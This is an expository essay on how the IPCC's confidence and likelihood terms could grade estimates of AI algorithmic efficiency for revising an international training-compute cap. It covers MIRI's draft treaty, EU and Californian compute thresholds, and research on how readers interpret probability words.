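# IPCC confidence and likelihood language applied to estimates of AI algorithmic efficiency

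## Why a compute cap needs an estimate of algorithmic efficiency

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses defined terms such as "very likely" and "medium confidence" to tell governments how sure scientists are of its findings. The same terms could grade estimates of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) algorithms improve. Those estimates would matter under an international compute cap, a legal limit on the computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. As algorithms improve, a fixed cap permits more capable models every year, so governments would have to lower it to preserve its effect. How far to lower it depends on the rate of improvement, which researchers can estimate only roughly. No treaty containing a compute cap is in force, so this is a question about how to design one.

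### Training compute and why a fixed cap loosens

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, from random starting values until its outputs fit the training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. People write these large totals as powers of ten, such as 10^24 FLOP, which is a one followed by 24 zeros.

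The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, has published the most detailed proposal for a compute cap. In a post explaining its choice of numbers, MIRI estimated that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. About 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had used more than ten times as much compute (10^25 FLOP) by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the proposal.

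MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably tell that before training ends, and by then a dangerous model may already exist. They use compute as a proxy for capability because a developer can calculate a training run's FLOP in advance, and an inspector can check the calculation against the number of chips and the hours they run.

A fixed compute cap permits more capable models as algorithmic efficiency rises. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability, and it rises with better algorithms, data and training methods. The annual efficiency factor, *g*, is the factor by which the compute needed for that level falls in a year. If *g* is 3, a developer needs a third as much compute a year later. After *t* years, a cap of *C* FLOP permits what *C* × *g*^*t* FLOP would have achieved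 at the start. At *g* = 3, a cap of 10^24 FLOP therefore permits after two years what 9 × 10^24 FLOP would have achieved at the start. To hold the permitted capability constant, governments would have to divide the cap by nine, to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

The answer is very sensitive to *g*. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates from 3 to 60. A cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP would fall to 3.3 × 10^23 after one year if *g* is 3, and to 1.7 × 10^22 if *g* is 60. These revised caps differ by a factor of 20, and after a second year they would differ by a factor of 400.

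Lowering the cap also has a practical limit. Barnett points out that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, small, unmonitored groups of chips become enough to train one. MIRI's proposal leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s (widely used NVIDIA AI chips) unmonitored. MIRI calculates that such a cluster would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. After two years of progress at *g* = 3, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 81 days. A revised cap would still make the run illegal, but enforcing it would require finding the unmonitored cluster.

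Like algorithmic progress, greater use of inference compute weakens a limit on training. Inference means running the finished model, and a developer can use more compute there by letting the model reason at length or sample many answers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference, gives an illustration in which a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training needs only 10^24 FLOP of training when the model uses inference heavily. An estimate of *g* that holds inference fixed would miss this gain.

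### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty with commentary. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand, hand over code and data for review, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train freely. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training (further training of an existing model), because many models from before the agreement would already exceed the main cap.

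The limit would immediately prohibit training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Scher and colleagues estimate that this Chinese model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit. They set the limit low partly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and partly to leave a margin for algorithmic progress. MIRI expected such an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect. At *g* = 3, that delay alone would make a training run at the limit equivalent to one of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of drafting.

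The commentary cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical limits. The treaty limited the explosion itself, using a unit that represents the same energy in any decade. A compute cap is unusual because it limits an input, measured in FLOP, and the capability that a given amount of compute can produce changes from year to year.

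The draft tries to slow that change at its source by restricting research, including research into training methods that would sharply reduce the compute a general-purpose system needs. If the restriction worked perfectly, *g* would fall to 1 and the cap could stay where it was. Scher and colleagues do not count on this. They expect some progress to continue despite the ban, and they note that progress can come in jumps: the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth at once. The thresholds are therefore open to revision, and four of the draft's articles bear on how:

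- Article III creates two bodies, an Executive Council (initially the United States and China) and a Coalition Technical Body of experts under a Director-General. The Technical Body proposes changes, and each Council member can veto them. Where inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change a FLOP threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.
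- Article IV gives the Technical Body the power to modify the training thresholds by that procedure.
- Article XIII supplies the grounds. The Technical Body may test models that developers have trained legally, and the results "will inform whether the thresholds" need revision.
- Article XIV reserves fundamental changes for amendment by consensus of the Council and calls a review conference every three years. Other parties may recommend amendments, but the Council need not adopt them.

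The tests under Article XIII in effect measure algorithmic efficiency. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP passes tests that once required 10^24, efficiency has risen tenfold. But the draft allows monitored runs to use only techniques on an approved list, so testing legally trained models would provide little evidence about a new method used by a secret project. The Technical Body would have to estimate the efficiency gain from such methods using intelligence reports and past trends.

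None of these articles contains a formula, a value for *g*, or a rule about how certain the Technical Body must be before it lowers the cap. This omission matters because of the voting rules. Scher and colleagues present the consensus requirement as a protection against pressure to relax the thresholds, but it also lets a single Council member that disputes the estimate restore the old cap after 30 days.

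*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, compares eight proposals. Four would make training illegal above a set amount of compute, ranging from 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's proposal to 10^27 FLOP. At *g* = 3, that thousandfold gap equals a little over six years of algorithmic progress.

### Compute thresholds in existing law

Several laws already contain compute thresholds, but these do not cap compute. A developer may cross them if it meets the obligations that follow.

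The European Union's AI Act sets the lowest of the main compute thresholds. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page as it stood on 27 July 2026. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must assess and mitigate those risks and report serious incidents. These rules have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

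Article 51 also directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The article supplies no automatic formula for doing so (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular review periods and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups, in a study for the Commission in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026.

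The pressure in Brussels has mostly been to raise the EU's compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The EU threshold is meant to pick out the most advanced models, so raising it keeps the group small as ordinary models grow past 10^25 FLOP. A cap is meant to hold capability below a fixed level, so it needs to be lowered as algorithms improve. Governments could therefore accept the same estimate of *g* and still disagree about whether to raise or lower a threshold, unless they first agreed on its purpose.

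A 2023 US presidential order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but *Beyond Training* lists the order as revoked. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and assess catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

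California's adjustment clause is weaker than Europe's. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year against developments in technology and the scientific literature, and an analysis for the California Legislature puts the first deadline at 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that only the Legislature can adopt them. It adds that an earlier draft would have let the Attorney General rewrite the definitions directly.

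MIRI's cap would be a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. Support for a cap that low comes mainly from researchers and advocacy groups. Some in the industry want to slow development by other means: Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has asked for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). The US government opposes international regulation of AI in general, arguing that it would hold back innovation. The EU backs a much weaker measure than a cap, a Finnish and Norwegian initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

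### The IPCC as a model

Any body that revised a compute cap would need a way to tell governments how reliable its estimate of *g* was, and the IPCC has long experience with that problem. The United Nations Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization founded the IPCC in 1988, and it has 195 member states. Its authors are volunteer experts who assess published research on the physical science of climate change, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways to cut emissions. Outside experts review the drafts first, and governments join the review later. Each major report includes a short Summary for Policymakers (SPM), which governments approve line by line. People who want an expert review body for AI often point to the IPCC because scientists write its assessments and governments with opposed interests approve the summaries. A compute cap would likewise need an estimate made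 by specialists and accepted by both the US and Chinese governments.

The IPCC's timetable would be too slow for estimates of algorithmic efficiency. The IPCC publishes full assessments every five to seven years (IPCC, 2026), and at *g* = 3 the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 243 to 2,187 in that time. The IPCC's confidence and likelihood terms do not depend on that timetable, so a technical body could apply them to an estimate that it revised every few months.

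Whether that would help depends on three questions. What grade would current estimates of *g* deserve under the IPCC's rules? How would governments change that grade if they had to agree on its wording and knew that a legal limit would follow from it? Should the revised cap be stated as a single number, a range, or a number with a stated probability of being low enough?

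## Likelihood and confidence: what the IPCC terms mean

IPCC authors grade their findings on two scales. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, and confidence is how well the evidence and expert agreement support a finding. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines both scales. The IPCC first used these definitions in its fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014, and kept them for the sixth.

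### The likelihood scale

Each likelihood term stands for a range of probabilities:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | more than 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
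| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The terms with an asterisk are optional extras that some authors had used in the fourth assessment.

Most of the ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 97% is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely" at once. Authors are supposed to choose the most informative wording, so "likely" suggests a probability below 90%, but the definition does not guarantee this. The boundaries are also deliberately fuzzy, so the difference between 65% and 67% is unimportant.

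A likelihood term can apply to an event or to a range of values. If a technical body found that the annual efficiency factor *g* was "likely" between 2 and 5, it would be giving that range a probability of at least 66%, which leaves up to 34% for values outside it. The statement would not show how probable values above 5 were, and a cap revised on the basis of the range would be too loose if *g* were that high.

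The probabilities may come from statistical analysis, computer models, or formal elicitation, a structured procedure for asking experts to state probabilities. Where authors have enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a number, such as 90–95%, or a full probability distribution to any of the terms. They also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. A probability near one half is a claim about the outcome, and authors who know too little to make that claim should describe the state of the evidence instead.

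### The confidence scale

A confidence rating starts from separate judgments of evidence and agreement. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement as low, medium or high. Agreement means consensus across the scientific community, not just within the chapter team. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion.

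The two ratings form a grid of nine combinations, from "limited evidence, low agreement" in one corner to "robust evidence, high agreement" in the opposite corner. Confidence increases along that diagonal through five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues left the level for each combination flexible, so two teams could reasonably assign different levels to "medium evidence, high agreement".

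Some findings should not receive a confidence level. When evidence is robust and agreement is high, authors give either a confidence level or a probability. When only one of these conditions holds, they do the same if they can, and otherwise report only their ratings of evidence and agreement. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only those ratings. They should present low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern, and explain why they are doing so. Authors may state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming, as they did in 2007 when they called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal".

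Confidence in this sense is not a probability and is unrelated to a statistical confidence interval. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, an observer could state with very high confidence that heads is about as likely as not. Conversely, a finding that some outcome has a 95% probability could still deserve low confidence if it came from a single untested model.

Under IPCC rules, a probability given without a confidence level implies high or very high confidence. An unqualified "very likely" therefore means that the probability is at least 90% and that good evidence supports this figure. Authors with less confidence should say so or avoid the likelihood term.

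In a well-known error, the fourth assessment said that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to melt completely by 2035, without the evidence to support that term. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the intended date was about three centuries later. The 2010 guidance calls for a "traceable account" of every key finding, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence, the agreement and the reasoning behind the grade. The guidance for the third and fourth assessments had already called for such accounts.

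### Criteria A to F

Mastrandrea and colleagues list six situations, labelled A to F, and match each to a form of statement. The last column below gives an invented example of a statement about *g* for each situation.

| | What authors know about a quantity | What they report | Example of the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It is ambiguous, poorly understood or not measurable | Evidence and agreement only | Limited evidence and low agreement on how much better data contribute to *g* |
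| B | Its direction, but not its size | Confidence, if possible | *g* is above 1 (high confidence) |
| C | Its order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible | *g* is closer to 10 than to 1 or 100 (medium confidence) |
| D | A range | A probability for the range, if possible; otherwise confidence | *g* is between 2 and 8 (medium confidence) |
| E | The probability of an event or range | Likelihood, with high or very high confidence | *g* is likely to exceed 3 |
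| F | A full probability distribution | A graph or percentiles, with high or very high confidence | The 5th percentile is 2, the median 4 and the 95th percentile 9 |

The 2005 version of the list ranked the six situations, and authors were to go as far down it as their knowledge allowed. The 2010 version dropped the ranking, but a practical threshold remains between D and E. Authors with a range but only moderate evidence for it can publish the range with a confidence level and no probability. To give a probability under E or F, they should have high confidence in it, though in practice they sometimes give one with medium confidence and label it as such.

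Under criterion C, authors whose result depends heavily on one assumption should also rate their confidence in that assumption. Under D, they should explain what determines the ends of the range and, where appropriate, give the probability of values outside it. From D onwards, they must also estimate how much the result is affected by structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the underlying model is the right one.

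### Warnings about expert judgment

Experts working in a group tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They also anchor, staying closer to a previously published value than new evidence justifies. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down a personal assessment of the uncertainty before the group discusses it. Otherwise, some views may not be properly considered and the final range may be too narrow. A body that revised *g* every few months would constantly risk anchoring, since each new estimate would start from the figure already in force.

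Experts also tend to underestimate structural uncertainty. In the guidance for its fourth assessment, the IPCC (2005) distinguished it from unpredictability, which comes from human behaviour and chaotic systems, and value uncertainty, which comes from missing or inaccurate data and poorly known parameters. Structural uncertainty comes from inadequate models, competing conceptual frameworks, vague definitions and omitted processes. A statistical interval usually covers only value uncertainty, because the analyst calculates it on the assumption that the model is correct. Two analysts can fit different models to the same data and get narrow intervals that do not overlap. Authors should therefore check how earlier published ranges changed over time and whether they covered every plausible source of error.

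The guidance also covers what to report. Authors should describe the tails of a distribution, where unlikely but severe outcomes lie, because risk depends on both probability and consequence. They should also consider stating a probability both ways, since people react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving. When one finding depends on another, they should consider grading the certainty of each separately. For example, experts could be very sure that a cap must fall to a fifth of its level if *g* is 5, but quite unsure whether *g* is 5.

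Mastrandrea and colleagues also note that authors can frame a finding to avoid either false positives (asserting something untrue) or false negatives (missing something true), and that each choice emphasises different information. If a body setting a compute cap avoided false positives, it would report only the efficiency gains it could firmly establish, and the cap would tend to stay too high. If it avoided false negatives, it would also count suspected gains and sometimes lower the cap without need.

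### How the scales changed

In the first two IPCC assessments, each chapter team described uncertainty in its own way. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the third assessment. Their confidence scale used probabilities, with "very high" meaning 95% or more, "medium" 33–67%, and "very low" 5% or less. They also provided terms for the state of knowledge, from "speculative" to "well established".

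The 2005 guidance kept a numerical confidence scale but changed the numbers. "Very high confidence" now meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, "high" about 8 in 10, "medium" about 5 in 10, "low" about 2 in 10 and "very low" less than 1 in 10. A separate likelihood scale defined "very likely" as a probability of more than 90%. In principle, confidence described whether a model or statement was correct and likelihood described whether an outcome would occur, but the difference was hard to maintain because both scales now used probabilities.

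According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, the three working groups expressed uncertainty differently. Working Group I, which covers physical science, mostly used likelihood. Working Group II, which covers impacts and adaptation, used both likelihood and confidence. Working Group III, which covers cutting emissions, used neither and reported only evidence and agreement.

In August 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, published a review of the IPCC with six recommendations on uncertainty. The council asked IPCC authors to explain how they reached their ratings and to give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence. It also objected to using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. In their note, finished that November, Mastrandrea and colleagues removed the numbers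 from the confidence scale and made evidence and agreement the basis of every key finding, including those that carry a likelihood.

The IPCC chose not to update the guidance for its sixth assessment, mainly because authors already knew it, and also for consistency with the fifth. The seventh assessment is now under way, and expert review of Working Group I's first draft was due to run from August to October 2026. The IPCC was still using the 2010 note at the start of that year. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for two IPCC workshops held in February, cites the note as the source of confidence statements. Slides from the workshops (IPCC, 2026) list confidence language among the specific requirements of an IPCC assessment.

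There is pressure to revise the 2010 note. One aim of the February workshops was to recommend how systematic reviews, which search and grade the literature by a fixed procedure, could strengthen the IPCC's uncertainty assessments. A workshop report from the University of East Anglia calls for new uncertainty protocols that work across disciplines. Skea and colleagues say the IPCC's general procedures are also due for a review, as their last major revision was in 2010 and 2011. These efforts do not appear to have produced a replacement for the note so far.

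### Does confidence rate an outcome or a probability?

How confidence relates to likelihood remained unclear after the IPCC removed the numbers from the confidence scale. In "very unlikely (medium confidence)", the medium confidence could apply either to knowledge about the outcome in general or to the specific claim that its probability is below 10%. *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* (Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, 2018) shows that the first reading leads to contradictions.

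Their example is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The fifth assessment contains three findings about it:

- It is likely (at least 66%) between 1.5 and 4.5°C, with high confidence.
- It is extremely unlikely (at most 5%) to be below 1°C, with high confidence.
- It is very unlikely (at most 10%) to be above 6°C, with medium confidence.

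The first finding also limits the extreme values. If at least 66% of the probability lies between 1.5 and 4.5°C, at most about a third is left for other values, including those above 6°C. Since this limit follows from a high-confidence finding by arithmetic, it should have high confidence too. Values above 6°C are then "unlikely" with high confidence and "very unlikely" with medium confidence. This conflicts with a natural interpretation of the grades, that scientists have good evidence about low and middling values and weaker evidence about extreme ones. If confidence belongs to the outcome, one outcome has two incompatible grades.

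The same problem appears in the other direction. A probability of at most 10% that the value is above 6°C means a probability of at least 90% that it is 6°C or lower, so both statements must have medium confidence. Yet the second statement covers all the low and middle values in the other two findings, which have high confidence.

Helgeson and colleagues resolve the conflict by attaching confidence to the probability statement. For example, the evidence can be very strong that the chance of exceeding 6°C is at most a third, but only fairly good that it is at most a tenth. A report can include both statements, which together give the reader more information than either alone.

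They express this mathematically with nested sets of probability distributions. A single distribution spreads a probability of 1 over all possible values of climate sensitivity. Because scientists cannot justify choosing one distribution, each confidence level gets a set of distributions that the evidence does not rule out. The probability of an outcome at that level is a range, from the lowest value that any distribution in the set gives it to the highest.

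In the climate example, the high-confidence set contains every distribution that satisfies the first two findings, including some that put almost all the leftover third of the probability above 6°C. The medium-confidence set is nested inside it and contains only the distributions that also satisfy the third finding, so none of them puts more than a tenth of the total probability above 6°C. A group of findings is logically consistent if some nested sets of distributions satisfy them all. Authors could check this before publication, and would rarely need more than two sets.

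This account implies a trade-off between precision and confidence. Authors can raise their confidence without new research by widening the probability range. At the extreme, they can be completely confident that a probability lies between 0 and 100%. "High confidence" therefore means little unless the reader knows how precise the claim is.

A body estimating *g* would face the same trade-off. It might report that *g* is unlikely to exceed 10 (high confidence) and very unlikely to exceed 10 (medium confidence). Governments that required high confidence would have to allow for a chance of up to one in three that *g* was above 10, while those that accepted medium confidence could plan for a chance of at most one in ten. Both statements would rest on the same science, and the choice between them would depend on how much risk the governments accepted.

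### Two rival views

The order of steps in the 2010 guidance suggests a different approach, in which authors assess confidence first. They rate the evidence and agreement, choose a confidence level, and assign a probability only if that level is high enough. This is easy to follow and discourages authors from putting numbers on topics they barely understand. But because the confidence level is fixed before anyone has proposed a probability, each outcome can have only one level, and the contradiction in the climate findings returns.

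Helgeson and colleagues consider and reject two defenses of this approach. Authors could use a single confidence level for every statement about the same quantity, but then they could not say that they know less about the extremes. Or they could deny that confidence in a finding carries over to its mathematical consequences, but then nobody could use the grades in further calculations, such as working out a revised cap from a graded estimate of *g*.

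Others would report likelihood alone wherever authors can estimate it. Katharine Mach and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2010 note, recommended this in 2017 as the preferred option for the sixth assessment. They also proposed replacing the confidence scale with five categories of scientific understanding: limited, emerging, medium, divergent and robust. A single grade is simpler to read, and many IPCC authors and readers find it confusing to combine two scales. A second scale is also redundant if a probability is just a degree of belief, because being sure of a finding then already means giving it a high probability.

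Helgeson and colleagues reply by citing the economist John Maynard Keynes, who distinguished a probability from the weight of evidence behind it. The IPCC gave the same range for climate sensitivity, 1.5 to 4.5°C, in 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2013. Far more research supported that range in 2013 than in 1990, but the likelihood statement alone does not show this. If two policies rest on findings with equal likelihoods, it seems reasonable to prefer the policy with more evidence behind it.

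The weight of evidence also affects how much an estimate is likely to change when new results appear. An observer would give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin that nobody has tossed and to one that has landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses, but ten heads in a row should change the estimate only for the untossed coin. Likewise, an estimate of *g* based on a few studies could change a lot when the next study is published. Governments that saw only a likelihood would not know whether to expect such a change. The case for keeping some measure of evidence is therefore stronger for *g* than for a quantity that scientists have studied for decades.

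The nested-sets proposal also has drawbacks. IPCC authors work to tight deadlines, and a more exact system would leave them less time to read the literature. Looser terms also make it easier for them to settle disagreements. Helgeson and colleagues accept that it may sometimes be better to move the confidence rating out of the summary and into the traceable account, where specialists can still find it.

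### How authors use the terms

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted 3,191 graded terms in Working Group I's contribution to the fifth assessment, 1,979 for confidence and 1,212 for likelihood. In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were low to medium, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The summary's average confidence was 3.3 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The most certain grades on either scale made up at most 8% of the terms in every part of the report.

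The researchers call this language "remarkably conservative", given the scientific consensus that humans are warming the climate. They offer three explanations. First, the guidance encourages authors to report unlikely extremes and to leave established facts ungraded. Second, climate science produces many uncertain details for each certain conclusion. For example, the summary stated as a fact that the climate system had taken up energy, then graded ten drivers, six of which received only low or medium confidence. Third, years of attacks from opponents of climate policy may have made scientists more cautious, an effect known as seepage.

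The counts support the first two explanations better than the third. We cannot tell from a total of graded terms why an author chose a particular one, and leaving out plain facts lowers the average by itself. The average also depends partly on which range authors choose to report. IPCC authors most often give a "likely" range, but they could widen many of these ranges and call them "very likely" with no change in the science.

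The terms have also become more frequent. The summaries in the fourth assessment averaged 4.3 per page, and the two special reports of 2019, on land and on the oceans and ice, had about 11. Confidence terms have largely displaced the others. They made up 79% of the graded terms in the summary of the 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, 94% in the land report and more than 98% in the report on oceans and ice. This is partly because research on land use and adaptation produces fewer numerical models than atmospheric physics does. Habit also plays a part. In the 1.5°C report, 71% of all likelihood terms appeared in one chapter, which had 42% of the report's authors with experience in Working Group I.

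IPCC authors do not apply the scales consistently. Mach and colleagues, in the most comprehensive analysis of the terms in the fifth assessment, concluded that author teams "adopted a spectrum of approaches" to the relationship between confidence and likelihood (quoted in Helgeson and colleagues). Teams often failed to explain how they had handled the overlap. Some lowered a likelihood term because they had doubts about the evidence, which is the trade-off Helgeson and colleagues describe, but did not tell the reader.

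After governments approved the two special reports of 2019, fourteen IPCC authors and officials described in interviews how they used the confidence and likelihood terms. Most treated the evidence-and-agreement grid as a conversion table that gives the correct confidence level for each box. Two thought a confidence rating commits the authors personally to a finding, whereas the other ratings only describe the literature. Most regarded a likelihood as the output of a particular model or statistical study, which authors must then judge separately. One considered "very confident" and "very likely" practically equivalent.

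These differences could change the meaning of a finding about *g*. Two experts might both write that *g* is "very likely" above 3, but one might mean that a model gave this result in more than 90% of its runs, and the other that, all things considered, the claim is at least 90% probable. The first claim could be true even if the model were poor. A technical body would need to choose one meaning before grading any findings.

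The interviews also showed that some teams added the graded terms after writing most of the text. Several authors blamed mistakes on a lack of time or training. One team had a consistent set of glacier projections that it could have described with likelihood terms. It rated them medium confidence instead, because the models were relatively simple, but it did not treat similar cases the same way throughout the chapter.

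Findings with low confidence are fairly common in the chapters of the special reports but almost absent from their summaries. The authors said that summaries have little space, and that governments ask why they should read about things scientists do not know. By contrast, a technical body responsible for a compute cap would have to report an estimate of *g* at every revision, however weak the evidence, because the new cap would depend on it.

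## How readers understand the terms

The IPCC's likelihood terms are ordinary words with special definitions, and a reader who does not know a definition assumes the ordinary meaning. Psychologists have measured the difference by showing people sentences from IPCC reports and asking what probability the authors had in mind. Most readers place the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. Putting the numbers beside the words only partly corrects this.

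### Experiments with lay readers

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. The volunteers read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of which the researchers reworded to include more negative terms. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the intended probability and the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant.

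One group of volunteers saw only the sentences. Another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The rest saw a range of numbers in each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". This was either the IPCC's full range or a narrower one, 5 or 10 percentage points wide.

When the text gave no numbers, the volunteers' median reading of "very likely" was 86%, slightly below the IPCC's minimum of 90%, but a quarter of them put the term below 70%. They misread "very unlikely" much more. The IPCC defines it as at most 10%, but the median reading was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". The table of definitions helped little. Volunteers gave a range entirely within the IPCC's in 6% of cases without the table and 14% with it.

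When the sentence included numbers, the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's limits fell from 53% to 41%. Readers also noticed the width of the range, and their own ranges for "very likely" typically spanned 11 percentage points after the narrow version and 23 after the full one. A technical body with good evidence could therefore write "likely (70–80%)" and expect readers to notice the extra precision.

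In 2014 Budescu and three co-authors published a much larger version of the experiment, with almost 11,000 responses from 24 countries in 17 languages. Budescu (2016) summarised it for an IPCC meeting on communication in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. Participants read eight IPCC sentences. A randomly chosen half of the participants saw the words and the table of definitions, and the others saw the numerical range beside each term. In every sample, readers again interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC defines them. The share of answers that matched the IPCC's definitions rose from 27% with words alone to 40% with numbers, and it roughly doubled for the two extreme terms.

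| Term | IPCC definition | Median reading, 2009: words only | Median reading, 2009: with numbers | Matching answers, 2014: words only | Matching answers, 2014: with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% | 16% | 32% |

According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of participants in 2014 took "very likely" to mean around 70%. That is well below the Illinois median, perhaps because the earlier volunteers came from a university.

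Sixty percent of readers missed a range that was in front of them. Budescu's explanation, in an interview with Verma, Howgego and Padma for the science news site SciDev.Net, is that some people cannot fully suppress their own opinion of the event, even when asked only what the authors meant. Delegates arguing over a compute cap would have strong opinions too. A delegate who believed that algorithms improve slowly might read "very likely" as a weaker claim than one who feared rapid progress would.

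Readers' tendency to interpret the terms as closer to 50% could favour either a looser or a tighter cap, depending on which finding the delegates are discussing. Suppose a technical body reports that the annual efficiency factor *g* is "very likely" above 3. A reader who takes this as 70% sees a 30% chance that dividing the cap by three each year is stricter than necessary, when the body meant at most 10%, and may favour a looser cap. If the body instead reports that *g* is "very unlikely" to exceed 10, a reader who takes this as 33% sees that much chance that even a tenfold cut is too small, and may demand a bigger one.

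### New definitions, or numbers alone

Budescu attributes part of the misunderstanding to the IPCC's definitions. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) calculated the boundaries that best fitted American participants' everyday understanding of the four terms. The IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" proved much too narrow and too close to 100% and 0%. The researchers then rescored British and Australian participants' interpretations of the IPCC sentences. About 40% matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

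Some of this improvement occurs because readers' interpretations are more likely to fall within a wider range, but a wider range for "very likely" gives readers less information. A new body could still adopt such definitions more easily than the IPCC, which has used the old ones in decades of reports. Budescu also recommends categories that do not overlap and a numerical range with every use of a term.

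If readers rely mostly on the numerical range, the likelihood word beside it may be unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin (2023), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this with 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States. They used NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" 10–40%. Participants read an invented intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians, which gave the probability as a word, a word with its range, or the range alone.

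When participants saw only the word, their median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, so the typical participant hardly distinguished between them. Many answered exactly 50%, and about one in nine also gave 50% as both the lowest and highest possible value, which suggests that they could not turn the word into a number. Almost nobody did this when the forecast included a range. Participants read the forecast equally well with the range alone and with the word and range together, so adding the word made no measurable difference.

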